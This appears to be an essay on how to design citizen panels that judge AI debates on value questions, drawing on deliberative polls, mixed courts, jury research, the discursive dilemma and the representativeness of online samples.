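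An advantage of this kind pushes every group the same way, so mixing people with different views doesn't remove it. The tutor debate could easily have such an advantage. A panellist who wants the parents told can ask who will answer for it if the boy dies, and it is awkward to tell a table of strangers that the risk is small. If so, every table might move towards disclosure, and averaging their results wouldn't correct for that. The advantage might instead lie with the other side, since a story of betrayal can also be persuasive. Organisers can find out whether discussion favours one side only by recording what people thought before they talked.

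### When discussion brings people closer together

The opposite happened at America in One Room, a Deliberative Poll that Fishkin, Siu and colleagues describe in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021). In September 2019 a stratified random sample of 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They met in randomly assigned, moderated groups of about 13, which agreed on questions for panels of competing experts. Everyone received a briefing, checked by experts with opposing views, that gave the best arguments for and against each of 47 proposals. Participants rated every proposal from 0 to 10 in a confidential questionnaire before and after the weekend. A control group of 844 answered the same questions without attending.

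Fishkin and his colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. A proposal qualified if at least 15 percent of each party started at opposite ends of the scale and most of those in each party who took a side leaned towards their own party's end. According to Stanford News (2021), Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on 22 of the 26, significantly so on 19 of those.

This is strong evidence that talking across party lines need not drive people apart, but weaker evidence that the moderate views were better, because two parties can converge on a mistake. According to PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, participants eventually went back to their old views, although they were more likely to take part in civil society in the long run. Judges might also go back on their verdict about the tutor, which is another reason to repeat the vote some weeks later.

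A yes-or-no vote would also miss much of what happened in Dallas. Suppose a panellist starts at 9 on a scale where 10 means "always tell the parents", and the discussion brings her down to 6. She has changed her mind a good deal, but she still votes for disclosure. Organisers who want to know how discussion changes panellists' views should ask for a rating as well as a vote.

In a Finnish experiment reported in *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä tested whether discussion groups need a mix of views to avoid polarization. They used a survey to find people with permissive or restrictive views on immigration, then randomly assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups. People with anti-immigrant attitudes became more tolerant even when they talked only to each other, contrary to the usual theory that they would become more hostile to immigration. Both kinds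 of group learned similar amounts, so information may partly explain the change.

Grönlund and his colleagues conclude that the norms of deliberation can reduce the harm done by discussion among like-minded people. A smaller Finnish experiment tested this more directly. Researchers sorted 187 Finnish speakers into groups that agreed about the status of the Swedish language, then gave some groups a facilitator and discussion rules and let the others talk freely. Opinions tended to become more extreme in the groups without rules, and the rules seemed to limit this in the other groups.

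Polarization can be a reasonable result of discussion. *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017) compares the people who became more extreme in a Finnish experiment on immigration with those who became more moderate. The two groups had similar social backgrounds and didn't differ in how they thought or felt, so organisers can't expect to screen out the polarizers in advance. Lindell and colleagues also object to treating moderation as success and polarization as failure. That objection seems right in the tutor case. A father who learns from the discussion how often teenagers stop seeking help after a betrayal may have a good reason to move from mild to firm support for confidentiality.

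### Which part of the design matters?

America in One Room differed from the Colorado experiment in at least four ways: its groups were mixed rather than like-minded, moderators ran them, everyone had a balanced briefing, and nobody had to reach a joint decision.

The Finnish results suggest that mixed membership isn't essential if a group has good rules. Sunstein had noticed by 2000 that the groups in Fishkin's polls did not systematically polarize, and he gave most of the credit to the briefing materials that everyone received on each issue. But Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier polls, people who received only information changed their minds little or not at all. A briefing may work mainly by ensuring that the discussion afterward includes arguments from both sides. An AI debate could do the same, at least for the two positions that the debaters defend.

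The effect of not requiring a group verdict is harder to assess, because none of these experiments varied it alone. People who must agree before they can go home will put pressure on holdouts, and Fishkin's polls avoid this by asking each participant for a confidential opinion. A tutor panel can have all four features at little extra cost, so organisers don't need to wait to find out which matters most.

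### Judges who talked after an AI debate

Discussing partisan politics or immigration is very different from judging a debate between two AIs. In a 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues directly tested conferring among judges of AI debates, using 507 people recruited online. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. About half of the judges began with a true general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners have existed, and the rest began with a false one.

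Each judge chose between two more specific statements, one true and one false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the debate conditions, the judge then read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and answered again. Some judges then joined a text chat. In the all-human version, two to four judges talked for three to ten minutes, while one of the researchers posted neutral prompts to keep everyone involved. In another version, one person chatted with two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements. After the chat, the judges answered a third time.

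| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after the debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, three votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

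The debate helped people answer correctly, but discussing it afterwards did not. Going by the percentages, seven of the 127 people who discussed the debate with others gave up a correct answer during the chat and six found one. Yet their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In consultancy, confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly. Panellists' greater confidence after a discussion is therefore not much reason to trust their verdict more.

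The groups in the two voting rows never actually voted. Carro and colleagues assembled the 72 groups of three afterwards, from individual judges who had read the same debate. The rise from 45.8 to 65.3 percent compares these groups before and after the debate, so it mostly measures the effect of the debate. Weighting votes by confidence beat a simple majority by only two groups out of 72, and it had the same lead before the debate. Most of what voting added could come from ordinary pooling of individual judgments. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, individual judges were right about 59 percent of the time after the debate, and Condorcet's formula gives a majority of three such judges a 63 percent chance of being right.

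Among judges who were at least 75 percent sure after reading the debate, 74 percent were right, compared with 61 percent of all the judges in that analysis. A developer could therefore use judges' confidence scores on factual points, such as whether a study of teenage cannabis use found what a debater claims. It should collect the scores before the judges confer, because discussion raised confidence without raising accuracy.

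Weighting votes by confidence would be a mistake on the tutor question itself. Someone who is 95 percent sure that parents have a right to know isn't better informed than someone who feels torn, and may have thought less about the boy. It would also undo much of what the lottery achieves by seating people regardless of how sure of themselves they are.

These results don't settle whether a tutor panel should confer. The judges typed to strangers for ten minutes, which is a poor substitute for a day of discussion in person, and the groups were tiny. They were also volunteers from a recruitment website rather than a panel drawn by lot. By a rough calculation, the data from 127 people are still consistent with a real gain of up to about five points. Most importantly, the questions had right answers that the debate had already argued over. Discussion might help more with a question of value, where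 a panellist's own experience can be more relevant than it is to a question about black holes. The experiment does show that we shouldn't assume discussion improves accuracy without measuring it.

### What happened on the AI juries

The same researchers ran a much larger set of trials with AI judges and told many of the judges to hold a general belief that was either true or false. These trials are useful because they varied things that are expensive to vary with people.

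In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy stayed at about 50 percent when the judges discussed without having to agree. When they had to agree, it fell from 49 to 44 percent. Most of that drop came from panels where a majority held the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 93 percent before discussion to 82 percent after.

The judges mostly followed the majority. When agreement was optional, those in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25 percent of the time, against 8 percent for those in the majority. When the rules required agreement, the figures were 54 and 5 percent. Being right did little to keep judges in the minority from switching. Those who had been given the true belief abandoned the correct answer 26 percent of the time, while those given the false belief adopted it 18 percent of the time, though a gap of that size could be chance.

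When Carro and colleagues used several different models and gave each judge an invented background, discussion among seven judges raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. Uniform panels of seven got slightly worse after discussion. Because the mixed panels varied both the models and the backgrounds, it is unclear which helped. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference under any procedure.

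The human groups in this experiment gained nothing from talking, so a panel drawn by lot may not gain from it either, even though it is diverse. The experiment gives a stronger warning against requiring groups to agree, which did the most harm where the majority had started out right. Together with the Colorado experiment, this is a good reason never to ask a panel for a unanimous verdict on the tutor.

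### Ten tables instead of one room

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), Joaquín Navajas and colleagues combined discussion with independence. They had people answer general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, alone and then in small groups. Pooling the conclusions of a few groups gave better answers than averaging the whole crowd's separate guesses. Carro and colleagues note that a minute of discussion was enough to improve the answers.

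Estimating a height suits discussion especially well. Someone who knows that a storey is about three metres can correct a neighbour whose guess is off by a factor of five, and the group can settle on a number in between. A vote between "tell" and "don't tell" allows no such compromise. The nearest equivalent for the tutor is to ask where the rule should fall between "always tell" and "never tell", and that question would probably benefit more from discussion than the vote would.

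Keeping the tables apart also limits how many people one persuasive panellist can influence. Suppose that talking makes the votes of people at the same table correlate at 0.2, and that votes are otherwise independent. If 100 panellists all talk together, they are equivalent to about five independent judges. If they sit at ten separate tables, they are equivalent to about 36. The true figure would be lower, because everyone has seen the same debate or one like it, but separate tables would still have a large advantage.

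Navajas had his groups agree on an answer, which Fishkin deliberately avoids in his polls. One compromise is to let each table talk and then ask its members for their own answers in private. This loses whatever the group gained by agreeing, but the loss is worth accepting on a disputed value, because a joint answer would hide the views of anyone who was outvoted.

### A third AI in the jury room

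Some developers would like AI to help with the discussion as well as the debate. Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The group criticises the draft with the best combined ranking, and the system revises it. In trials in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators more often than not.

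Such a tool could help a tutor panel. A mediator looking for common ground might well suggest that the tutor warn students at the outset what it will pass on, even if neither debater has proposed it. Using the tool is also much cheaper than hiring a skilled human mediator for each of ten tables.

However, the panel has just spent hours listening to two AIs, and a third would be telling its members what they think. If the mediator comes from the company that built the debaters, it may share their biases. It also has a reason to choose wording that everyone can accept, and the easiest way to find such wording is to be vague about the point in dispute. Nearly every panellist could endorse a statement that the tutor should "respect students' privacy while taking their safety seriously", but it wouldn't settle their disagreement.

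The hybrid chats in Carro's experiment give a small reason for caution about including AI models in the judges' discussions. In these chats, people discussed the debate with two AI models without being told that they were AI. Their confidence rose from 71 to 76, but only three more of the 105 were right after the chat than before it, which could easily be luck. These models were advocates, though, and an AI mediator might work better.

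In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, written for DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) offer a rule of thumb for deciding which uses of AI to allow. They ask whether each use strengthens people's ability to deliberate or does the deliberating for them. They put "consensus generators" in the second group, because these combine people's views without requiring them to meet. They also include AI moderators that enforce fixed speaking times regardless of how the discussion is going. Practitioners complain of a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own words when organisers feed transcripts to a model and present the summary to a group as "what you said".

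Chwalisz and colleagues are more favourable to live translation, to private hints for inexperienced facilitators, and to software that points out when a group is close to agreeing without having dealt with a strong objection. They describe their claim that exercising these abilities leads to better decisions as a hypothesis. Even a tool that only points out objections has to select which ones to show. The safest course for a tutor panel is probably to allow transcription and translation during the discussion, and to keep any AI mediator out until the final vote is in. The mediator could then help draft the panel's reasons or advice, which the panellists would amend and approve themselves.

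### A procedure to test

No experiment has yet tried the following combination on an AI debate about values, but each part has some support from the research.

1. **A private vote.** Straight after the debate, each panellist votes, places the best rule on a scale from "always tell" to "never tell", gives a confidence score and writes down a reason. The organisers show the answers to nobody.
2. **Mixed tables.** The organisers use the votes to seat people in groups of ten. If 58 of 100 favour confidentiality, eight tables get six supporters and four opponents, and two tables are evenly split. With random seating, about 15 percent of tables would be split eight to two or worse.
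3. **An hour of moderated discussion.** Nobody has to agree on anything.
4. **Another private vote.** Panellists answer the same questions again, and the organisers publish both sets of results.

The discussion rules should mainly limit social comparison. Everyone speaks once before anyone replies, and describes something relevant to the question instead of announcing a position. Moderators never call for a show of hands or summarise the table's views. They have a list of the main arguments on both sides, prepared by people who disagree, and near the end they read out any that nobody has mentioned. If panellists dispute a fact, such as what the law says, an independent researcher answers in writing for every table at once, so that all groups vote with the same information. Facilitators have steered citizens' assemblies before, so the organisers should record the sessions and let outsiders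 listen. Members of very small minorities may also need a chance to talk separately first, because spreading opponents evenly leaves them alone at their tables.

To find out whether talking helps, the organisers could invite several hundred of the volunteers who didn't get a seat, show them the same debate, and have half of them reread the transcript alone for an hour while the other half discuss the debate. People sometimes change their minds just by thinking for longer, and without the group that rereads, the organisers would attribute those changes to the discussion too.

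Suppose support for confidentiality on the panel rises from 58 to 66. The organisers should look at who switched, in which direction and at which tables. If 14 people moved towards confidentiality and six moved away, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine, even if everyone had decided separately. If most of the 14 sat at two tables, the most likely explanation is a forceful speaker. A shift of similar size at every table could mean that a good argument had emerged in ten separate conversations, or that one side's case is easier to make aloud, as with the mock juries. The written reasons may help to distinguish these explanations, because panellists who were persuaded by an argument should be able to say what it was.

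The company should announce beforehand whether it will use the vote taken before discussion or the one taken after. For a training signal, the first vote is enough, because discussion takes an hour per debate and has not yet been shown to improve anything. For a general rule, the second vote is better, since informed public judgment is supposed to include thinking a question over, and most people do some of their thinking by talking. But if discussion reverses the majority, the company should adopt neither result and should put the question to a new panel, with the arguments that changed people's minds included in the debate.

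## Should experts sit alongside the citizens?

Ten panellists discussing the tutor could learn a lot from a school counsellor. She would know how parents tend to react to such news and what happens to the pupils afterwards. She might also end the discussion, because people who have never handled such a case may be reluctant to contradict someone who has. Courts in many countries seat professional judges beside ordinary citizens, so there is some evidence about how much citizens decide when they sit with experts.

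### Courts with two kinds of judge

American jurors deliberate without the judge, but in a mixed court, professional and lay judges deliberate together and vote on the same questions, usually both guilt and sentence. The voting rules determine what either group can decide without the other's votes.

| Court | Professional judges | Lay judges | Votes needed to convict | Can lay judges convict alone? | Lay votes needed to block a conviction |
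|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, lower criminal court | 1 | 2 | 2 of 3 | Yes | 2 |
| Sweden, district court | 1 | 3 | 3 of 4 | Yes | 2 |
| Japan, serious crimes | 3 | 6 | 5 of 9, including a professional | No | 5 |
| France, assize court | 3 | 6 | 7 of 9 | No | 3 |

The last column assumes that all the professionals want to convict. Only Japan and France choose these lay judges by lot from the general public. In Sweden, political parties nominate them. German lay judges serve for five years and tend to be well-educated, middle-class people in their fifties and sixties, according to *Understanding the German Mixed Tribunal* (Machura, 2016).

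Japan introduced its mixed court in 2009, after several wrongful convictions in death penalty cases. *Judgment by Peers* (Hans, Diamond and colleagues, 2024) reports that the conviction rate has stayed at 98 percent or more since then, so adding six citizens has not made acquittals common.

Japan's rule wouldn't transfer well to the tutor case. Requiring a professional's vote for a conviction protects defendants, and the law defaults to acquittal when the judges can't agree. The tutor question has no neutral default, because experts who vetoed a verdict in favour of telling the parents would be imposing silence, one of the two answers in dispute.

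France has recently taken citizens out of many serious trials. Since 2023 most rape cases have gone to courts with five magistrates and no jurors, according to Le Courrier de France's *Des députés votent pour rendre les viols à un jury citoyen* (2026). Université de Rouen's *Que va changer la généralisation des cours criminelles départementales* gives results from the pilot phase. The new courts heard 387 cases in 863 days, while assize courts would have needed an estimated 982 days, and each day cost about half as much. They acquitted at a similar rate, but more of their verdicts went to appeal. Defendants may have found a verdict without citizens harder to accept. They may also have wanted a jury, since appeals still go to an assize court, which has one, as IHEMI's *La généralisation des cours criminelles départementales* (2022) explains.

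The change remains controversial. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee voted to give rape cases back to juries, but the full chamber soon reversed that vote for most such cases, according to LCP's *Loi intégrale* (2026).

### Who persuades whom?

German lay judges seldom use the power their votes give them. Gerhard Casper and Hans Zeisel surveyed presiding judges for a 1972 study and found that lay judges rarely changed a verdict on guilt, though they had some influence on sentences. Rennig (2001), in *Influence of Lay Assessors and Giving Reasons for the Judgement*, adds that lay judges have almost no chance of prevailing unless they agree with each other.

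The lay judges report more influence. In Machura's surveys, over 70 percent of those in two criminal courts and about half of those in administrative courts said that at least some cases would have ended differently without lay judges. Lay and professional judges both have reasons to overstate their own influence, and researchers can seldom check their accounts against a formal vote, because German judges usually talk until everyone seems to agree.

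Low rates of dissent don't prove that the professionals dominate. Police, prosecutors and a judge have dropped weak cases before the hearing, and many defendants confess. Organisers of a panel judging AI debates would instead choose questions on which people disagree.

Still, a German presiding judge has large advantages unrelated to voting. He runs the hearing, leads the deliberation and knows how courts have decided similar cases. In criminal courts he has usually read the case file, while the lay judges haven't. Machura found that reading the file and having enough opportunity to speak both helped lay judges in administrative courts get a dissenting opinion accepted. Formal education made no significant difference, which is encouraging for a panel that includes people who left school at 16. Hans and colleagues suggest testing whether lay judges contribute more when they speak first, or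 talk among themselves before the professionals join them.

Swedish lay judges have had a more visible effect. In *Politics in the Courtroom*, Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2015) studied 956 criminal cases in Gothenburg, most of them violent, in which the court had assigned lay judges more or less at random. Having a member of the far-right Sweden Democrats among the three lay judges raised the chance of conviction by 17 percentage points for defendants with Arabic-sounding names. Having a member of the Left Party, which calls itself feminist, raised it by 14 points when the victim was female. This method of assignment makes differences in the evidence an unlikely explanation.

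A professional judge sat on each of these benches and did not prevent the bias. The professional dissented in about 3 percent of the observations, and at least one lay judge did in about 5 percent. Lay judges from both parties also drew more centrist colleagues towards their own positions. To find out whether this changed verdicts, Anwar and colleagues simulated verdicts in which no judge influenced another. The real verdicts were more often unanimous, which suggests that some judges joined the majority once their votes could no longer change the result. But at least a third of the Left Party members' influence on their colleagues did change results.

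The pool of lay judges is politically balanced, because each party's share of it reflects the last election, but a panel of three drawn from it often isn't. One person with extreme views has far less weight on a panel of 100.

The Swedish results are more troubling for anyone who hopes to separate facts from values, because the judges' politics affected how they answered the factual question of whether a man hit someone.

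### When citizens decide without the judge

In *The American Jury* (1966), the classic comparison of judges and juries, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in about 3,500 criminal trials how they would have decided the case. Judge and jury agreed in 78 percent of trials, counting each hung jury as half an acquittal and half a conviction. The jury was more lenient than the judge in 19 percent and harsher in 3 percent.

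Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2004) repeated the comparison in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* with over 300 trials in four places and found nearly the same rate of agreement. Judges were again more inclined than juries to convict, especially when the evidence was of middling strength. Hans and colleagues also report substantial agreement in South Korea and in the Argentine province of Neuquén.

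These figures measure how often judges and juries agree, not how often they are right, though people often cite them to show that juries are competent. If each case has one correct verdict, either the judge or the jury must be wrong in each of the 22 percent of trials where they disagree. Their average accuracy therefore can't exceed 89 percent, and it will be lower if they are sometimes both wrong in the same trial.

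The direction of the disagreements matters more for a panel on values. If judges and juries differed only through random mistakes, we wouldn't expect one side to be more lenient six times as often as the other. Kalven and Zeisel's explanation is that close evidence "liberates" jurors to follow their own values. For example, a juror who can't tell whether a man acted in self-defence may ask whether he deserves prison. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) re-examines this explanation.

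Something similar could happen with the tutor. If the research on what happens after parents find out is inconclusive, experts and citizens may each fill the gap with their own values. An expert's confident reading of weak evidence would then be partly a moral judgment, and citizens would have trouble recognising it as one.

### Sixty-six citizens and thirty-three politicians

Ireland's Constitutional Convention, which ran from 2012 to 2014, had 66 randomly selected citizens and 33 politicians who had volunteered. Three of its recommendations led to referendums, including the one that legalised same-sex marriage in 2015.

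*The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2019) found no evidence that the politicians dominated the discussions. The politicians were slightly more liberal than the citizens, but this had little effect on the outcomes. *People with Politicians* (Suiter, Farrell and colleagues) argues that mixing politicians with citizens was one reason the Convention succeeded. The later assembly whose recommendations led to the 2018 referendum on abortion had 99 citizens and no politicians, so politicians can't be essential.

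Citizens outnumbered politicians two to one on the Irish panel, the same ratio as lay to professional judges in a lower German criminal court, so a lay majority alone doesn't explain why the politicians don't seem to have dominated. The politicians had no file that was kept from the citizens, and on a question like same-sex marriage they had little specialist knowledge that the citizens lacked. If that is the explanation, organisers who seat experts on a panel should at least give everyone the same documents and not let an expert chair it.

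Politicians were useful partly because they could defend the recommendations in parliament afterwards. Company executives could similarly make sure the verdict on the tutor took effect, but seating them would do more harm than good because it would give parents an obvious reason to doubt the panel's independence.

### Does anyone have moral expertise?

A counsellor knows more than most people about teenagers, but it is harder to say whether either she or a professor of ethics knows more than most people about what adults owe a 15-year-old.

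The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that some people should be better than others at moral questions. Someone who is used to moral arguments, and has time to collect the facts and think about them, ought to reach a sound conclusion more often than someone without these advantages. This is plausible, and it also supports giving panellists information and time.

The evidence on professional philosophers is less favorable. In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other people the same moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's, even though they knew this type of case well. It also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards. Philosophers also disagree about the foundations of ethics, and in a large 2020 survey the three main theories each attracted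 about a third of them. Whoever chose three ethicists for the tutor panel could therefore nearly determine the verdict.

Outsiders can identify a good weather forecaster by checking past forecasts against the weather, but they have no comparable way to check moral judgments. Popularity is a poor substitute for such a check. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated moral advice from the AI model GPT-4o slightly above advice from the ethics columnist of the *New York Times*. This could mean that the model is wise, or only that its advice is agreeable.

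Experience may be a better qualification than theory. German juvenile courts use lay judges with experience of education, and Machura found that professional judges tend to respect expert lay judges more than other lay judges. For the tutor, a lottery can select people with relevant experience without anyone certifying them as experts.

Ethicists can still help a panel without having a vote. One could ask whether a panellist's reason for keeping quiet about cannabis would also justify keeping quiet about a student who is starving herself. If the aim is informed public judgment, an ethicist's own moral views count no more than anyone else's.

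### Three places for an expert

The simplest design puts experts and citizens on one panel with equal votes. Suppose 100 citizens favour confidentiality by 52 to 48, and ten experts join them, eight of whom favour telling the parents. The experts' votes reverse the verdict to 56 to 54 for telling, even if they persuade no citizens. The experts may have been right about the facts, but the vote doesn't show whether they differed from the public on facts or on values. This design suits questions that are almost entirely factual, where the panel doesn't need to resemble the public.

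A second design has experts rule on the factual claims and citizens on the values. The AIs would debate once before specialists in adolescent health and once before the panel. The forum post that recommends citizens' assemblies for questions of value, but not for technical diagnosis, also considers two tasks that fall between these. Assemblies are too slow to manage an emergency, but they could decide beforehand what officials may do in one. They are also well suited to judging afterwards whether an institution acted within agreed norms.

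For the tutor, a panel might decide that staff may contact a student's parents without warning him first only if his life seems to be in danger. Engineers would investigate why the tutor had missed a cry for help, and a later panel would review whether the company had followed the rule. This is more practical than leaving facts to experts and values to citizens, because citizens take part before and after the experts' work.

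Under France's criminal code of 1808, twelve jurors decided guilt and five professional judges decided the sentence, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-1069/1070 QPC du 24 novembre 2023* (2023). Jurors who thought the likely sentence too harsh sometimes acquitted people they believed guilty. France gave jurors a say in sentencing in 1932, and since 1941 jurors and judges have decided both questions together. Experts who rule on the facts about cannabis could also misstate their findings to change the outcome. An expert who believes strongly in parental authority and knows that the citizens will tell parents only about serious risks has a reason to call the risk serious.

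In a third design, experts advise but don't vote. English lay magistrates decide cases in groups of two or three with a legal adviser, who answers questions of law and may join them while they deliberate. In 2016, Belgium added professional judges to its jury's deliberations without letting them vote. Removing the vote may reduce experts' influence less than expected, since German presiding judges get most of theirs in other ways. It would be safer for advisers to give evidence in front of everyone, answer questions and then leave. The panel should hear from at least two advisers who disagree, if any do.

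This third design leaves the verdict to a representative panel, but the citizens can ignore good advice. In some experiments, debate has made ordinary people more accurate on factual questions, so the risk may be tolerable for facts that both debaters can document. The risk is larger for statistical evidence that takes training to interpret.

### When the parts contradict the whole

Dividing the question can also create a logical problem, even if everyone is competent and honest. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described it in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit later named a general version the discursive dilemma.

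Suppose everyone agrees that the tutor should tell the boy's parents only if two things are true. Telling them must make serious harm much less likely, and preventing that harm must be important enough to justify breaking his confidence. A panel of 100 might divide like this:

| Panellists | Would telling prevent harm? | Would that justify breaking the confidence? | Should the tutor tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
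| 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 25 | Yes | No | No |
| 25 | No | Yes | No |
| 10 | No | No | No |
| Result | Yes, 65 to 35 | Yes, 65 to 35 | No, 60 to 40 |

Although each panellist's views are consistent, the panel as a whole accepts both conditions for telling the parents and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. An organiser who knew roughly how opinion was divided could get either verdict by choosing whether the panel votes on the conditions or the conclusion. Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting method can avoid all such contradictions if it must work for any consistent set of individual views, treat all voters equally and decide every proposition by the same rule.

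AI debate is especially prone to this problem because debaters are supposed to narrow a dispute to its most doubtful point. The debater arguing for silence will attack whichever condition looks weaker. In this example it loses 65 to 35 on either condition, although 60 of the 100 panellists agree with its conclusion. Sending different sub-questions to different groups of judges would have the same effect, and nobody would notice because no group would vote on the whole question.

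Having experts decide the first condition removes the contradiction only if the citizens believe them. Suppose the experts rule that telling would prevent harm. 25 of the panellists had doubted this but would accept it as a reason to tell. If they believe the experts, the panel supports telling by 65 to 35. If they don't, the company adopts a rule that 60 percent of the panel still opposes. If the experts rule that telling would not prevent harm, the tutor keeps quiet whatever the citizens think about privacy, so the experts alone have settled the question.

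The two conditions also leave out some people's views. A father who thinks parents have a right to know, whether or not knowing helps, can't express that by answering either question.

Organisers can avoid much of this by asking citizens for a verdict on the whole question under several assumptions about the facts. They might describe three situations, in which telling the parents of 100 such students would protect one, five or twenty of them from serious harm. Panellists vote on whether the tutor should tell in each situation, and the father can vote yes every time. The experts write down their own estimate before the vote, so they can't adjust it to the citizens' answers, and afterwards reveal which situation is closest to it.

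Suppose support for telling is 30 percent in the first situation, 46 in the second and 70 in the third. If the experts estimate that telling would protect between two and four students in 100, the verdict is against telling. If they estimate between three and fifteen, the evidence is too weak to settle the question, and the company knows that better research would be more useful than another panel. In practice, each situation would also have to include the number of students who would stop confiding in the tutor, so the number of combinations grows quickly. A panel could probably consider only four or five realistic ones carefully in a day. Experts with different views should choose them together, because leaving out a likely situation would be another way to decide the verdict in advance.

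## Can online workers or simulated citizens replace a panel drawn by lot?

A citizen panel takes months to recruit and can consider only a few questions in a day. A research website can supply 300 people within two to four days, often for a few dollars each, and a language model can imitate thousands of citizens in an afternoon. If verdicts from these online workers or simulated citizens nearly always matched a panel's, a developer could settle the tutor's rule and hundreds of others without recruiting a panel.

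### Where online judges come from

Most of the evidence on how people judge AI debates already comes from people recruited online. Rahman et al. recruited their judges on Prolific, and Carro et al. and Liu et al. also recruited online.

People hear about Prolific through word of mouth, social media and the company's outreach, according to *Patterns between evidence seeking behaviors, reasoning, and cognitive reflection*. They then choose from a list of paid studies. Chance events can affect who is in the pool. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (Cohen, Lempert and colleagues, 2026) describes how a blogger skewed the pool in 2021 by recommending the site to an audience of mostly young women as a way to make money.

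Prolific offers a "representative sample" for studies in Britain and the United States. The standard version divides the population into 50 subgroups by age, sex and ethnicity, and gives each subgroup places in proportion to its size. Other versions replace ethnicity with region or political affiliation, but none matches the population on education. Places go mainly to whoever claims them first. If some are still empty after 48 hours, the researcher can open them to people of other ages.

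Volunteers for a civic lottery select themselves too. But the lottery's organisers choose which addresses to invite, so they know which ones didn't reply and can contact them again. Prolific has no comparable list of invitees. Langer (2026) quotes the American pollsters' association as advising researchers to avoid claims of "representativeness" for volunteer panels.

### How they differ from the public

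Pew Research Center (2023) checked online samples against 28 benchmarks, mostly from government statistics. Samples of volunteers were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for panels recruited at random.

*Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares 1,510 Americans from Prolific's representative sample with 1,099 from the polling firm Ipsos and similar panels. The Ipsos sample also used quotas, so it is an imperfect benchmark, but it matched the census on education and income as well as age, sex, ethnicity and region.

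| | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 38.7% | 51.4% |
| Atheist, agnostic or no religion | 22% | 36% |
| Had talked with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Would ban the development of sentient AI | 66% | 57% |

The Prolific sample was also more liberal and saw less risk in AI. These differences could matter in the tutor case, since religion and trust in AI probably affect how people weigh a boy's privacy against his parents' authority. Matching a sample to the population on a few traits doesn't make it match on others. A Prolific sample in *Targeting anger for COVID-19 prevention* matched the American census on age, sex and ethnicity, but 67 percent of it was liberal.

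Very old people are nearly absent. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues tried to recruit evenly across adult ages. On the three websites where people pick their own studies, only three of about 570 participants were aged 80 or over.

Online panels also differ in how carefully their members answer. Raynes and Marlar (2026), in *Monitoring Data Quality in Probability-Based Internet Panels*, looked for 21 signs of careless answering, such as racing through pages or ticking the same box all the way down. Volunteers from seven commercial vendors averaged 1.9 of these signs, while members of Gallup's randomly recruited panel, who took a slightly different survey, averaged 0.7.

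Prolific's users are more careful than most volunteers, but they seem to be less representative. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* covers 13,053 people, and Cohen and colleagues summarise its result as a trade-off in which Prolific gave better data from less representative people, while a large commercial panel did the reverse. A developer choosing where to recruit judges online therefore faces much the same choice as one deciding whether to select judges for skill. Debate experiments may also slightly overstate the public's accuracy, because people who enjoy online studies are probably quicker readers than the average panellist.

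### Why weighting doesn't solve the problem

Pollsters correct for missing groups by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others'. Suppose 500 online judges vote on the tutor. Only five of them, or 1 percent, left school without a diploma, compared with 10 percent of the public. To restore the right share, the developer gives each of the five a weight of 10 and each of the other 495 a weight of 0.91. If one of the five changes her vote, the result moves by two percentage points, eleven times as much as if one of the other judges did.

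The statistician Leslie Kish worked out what this costs in precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here the weights add up to 500 and their squares add up to 909, so the effective sample size is 500² / 909 = 275. The 500 judges the developer paid for give only the precision of 275. In a random sample, that would widen the margin of error from 4.4 to 5.9 percentage points. With volunteers the real uncertainty is larger, because the formula leaves out any bias in who signed up.

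Weighting can't remove that bias. Pew Research Center notes that having the right share of Hispanics in a survey does little good if they differ systematically from other Hispanics. Suppose 40 percent of all early school-leavers want the tutor to keep the boy's secret, but 60 percent of those on the website do, perhaps because they are more comfortable with technology. Among everyone else, 58 percent want this, both on the website and off it. True support is then 56.2 percent. The unweighted sample gives 58.0 percent and the weighted one 58.2, so weighting makes the estimate slightly worse.

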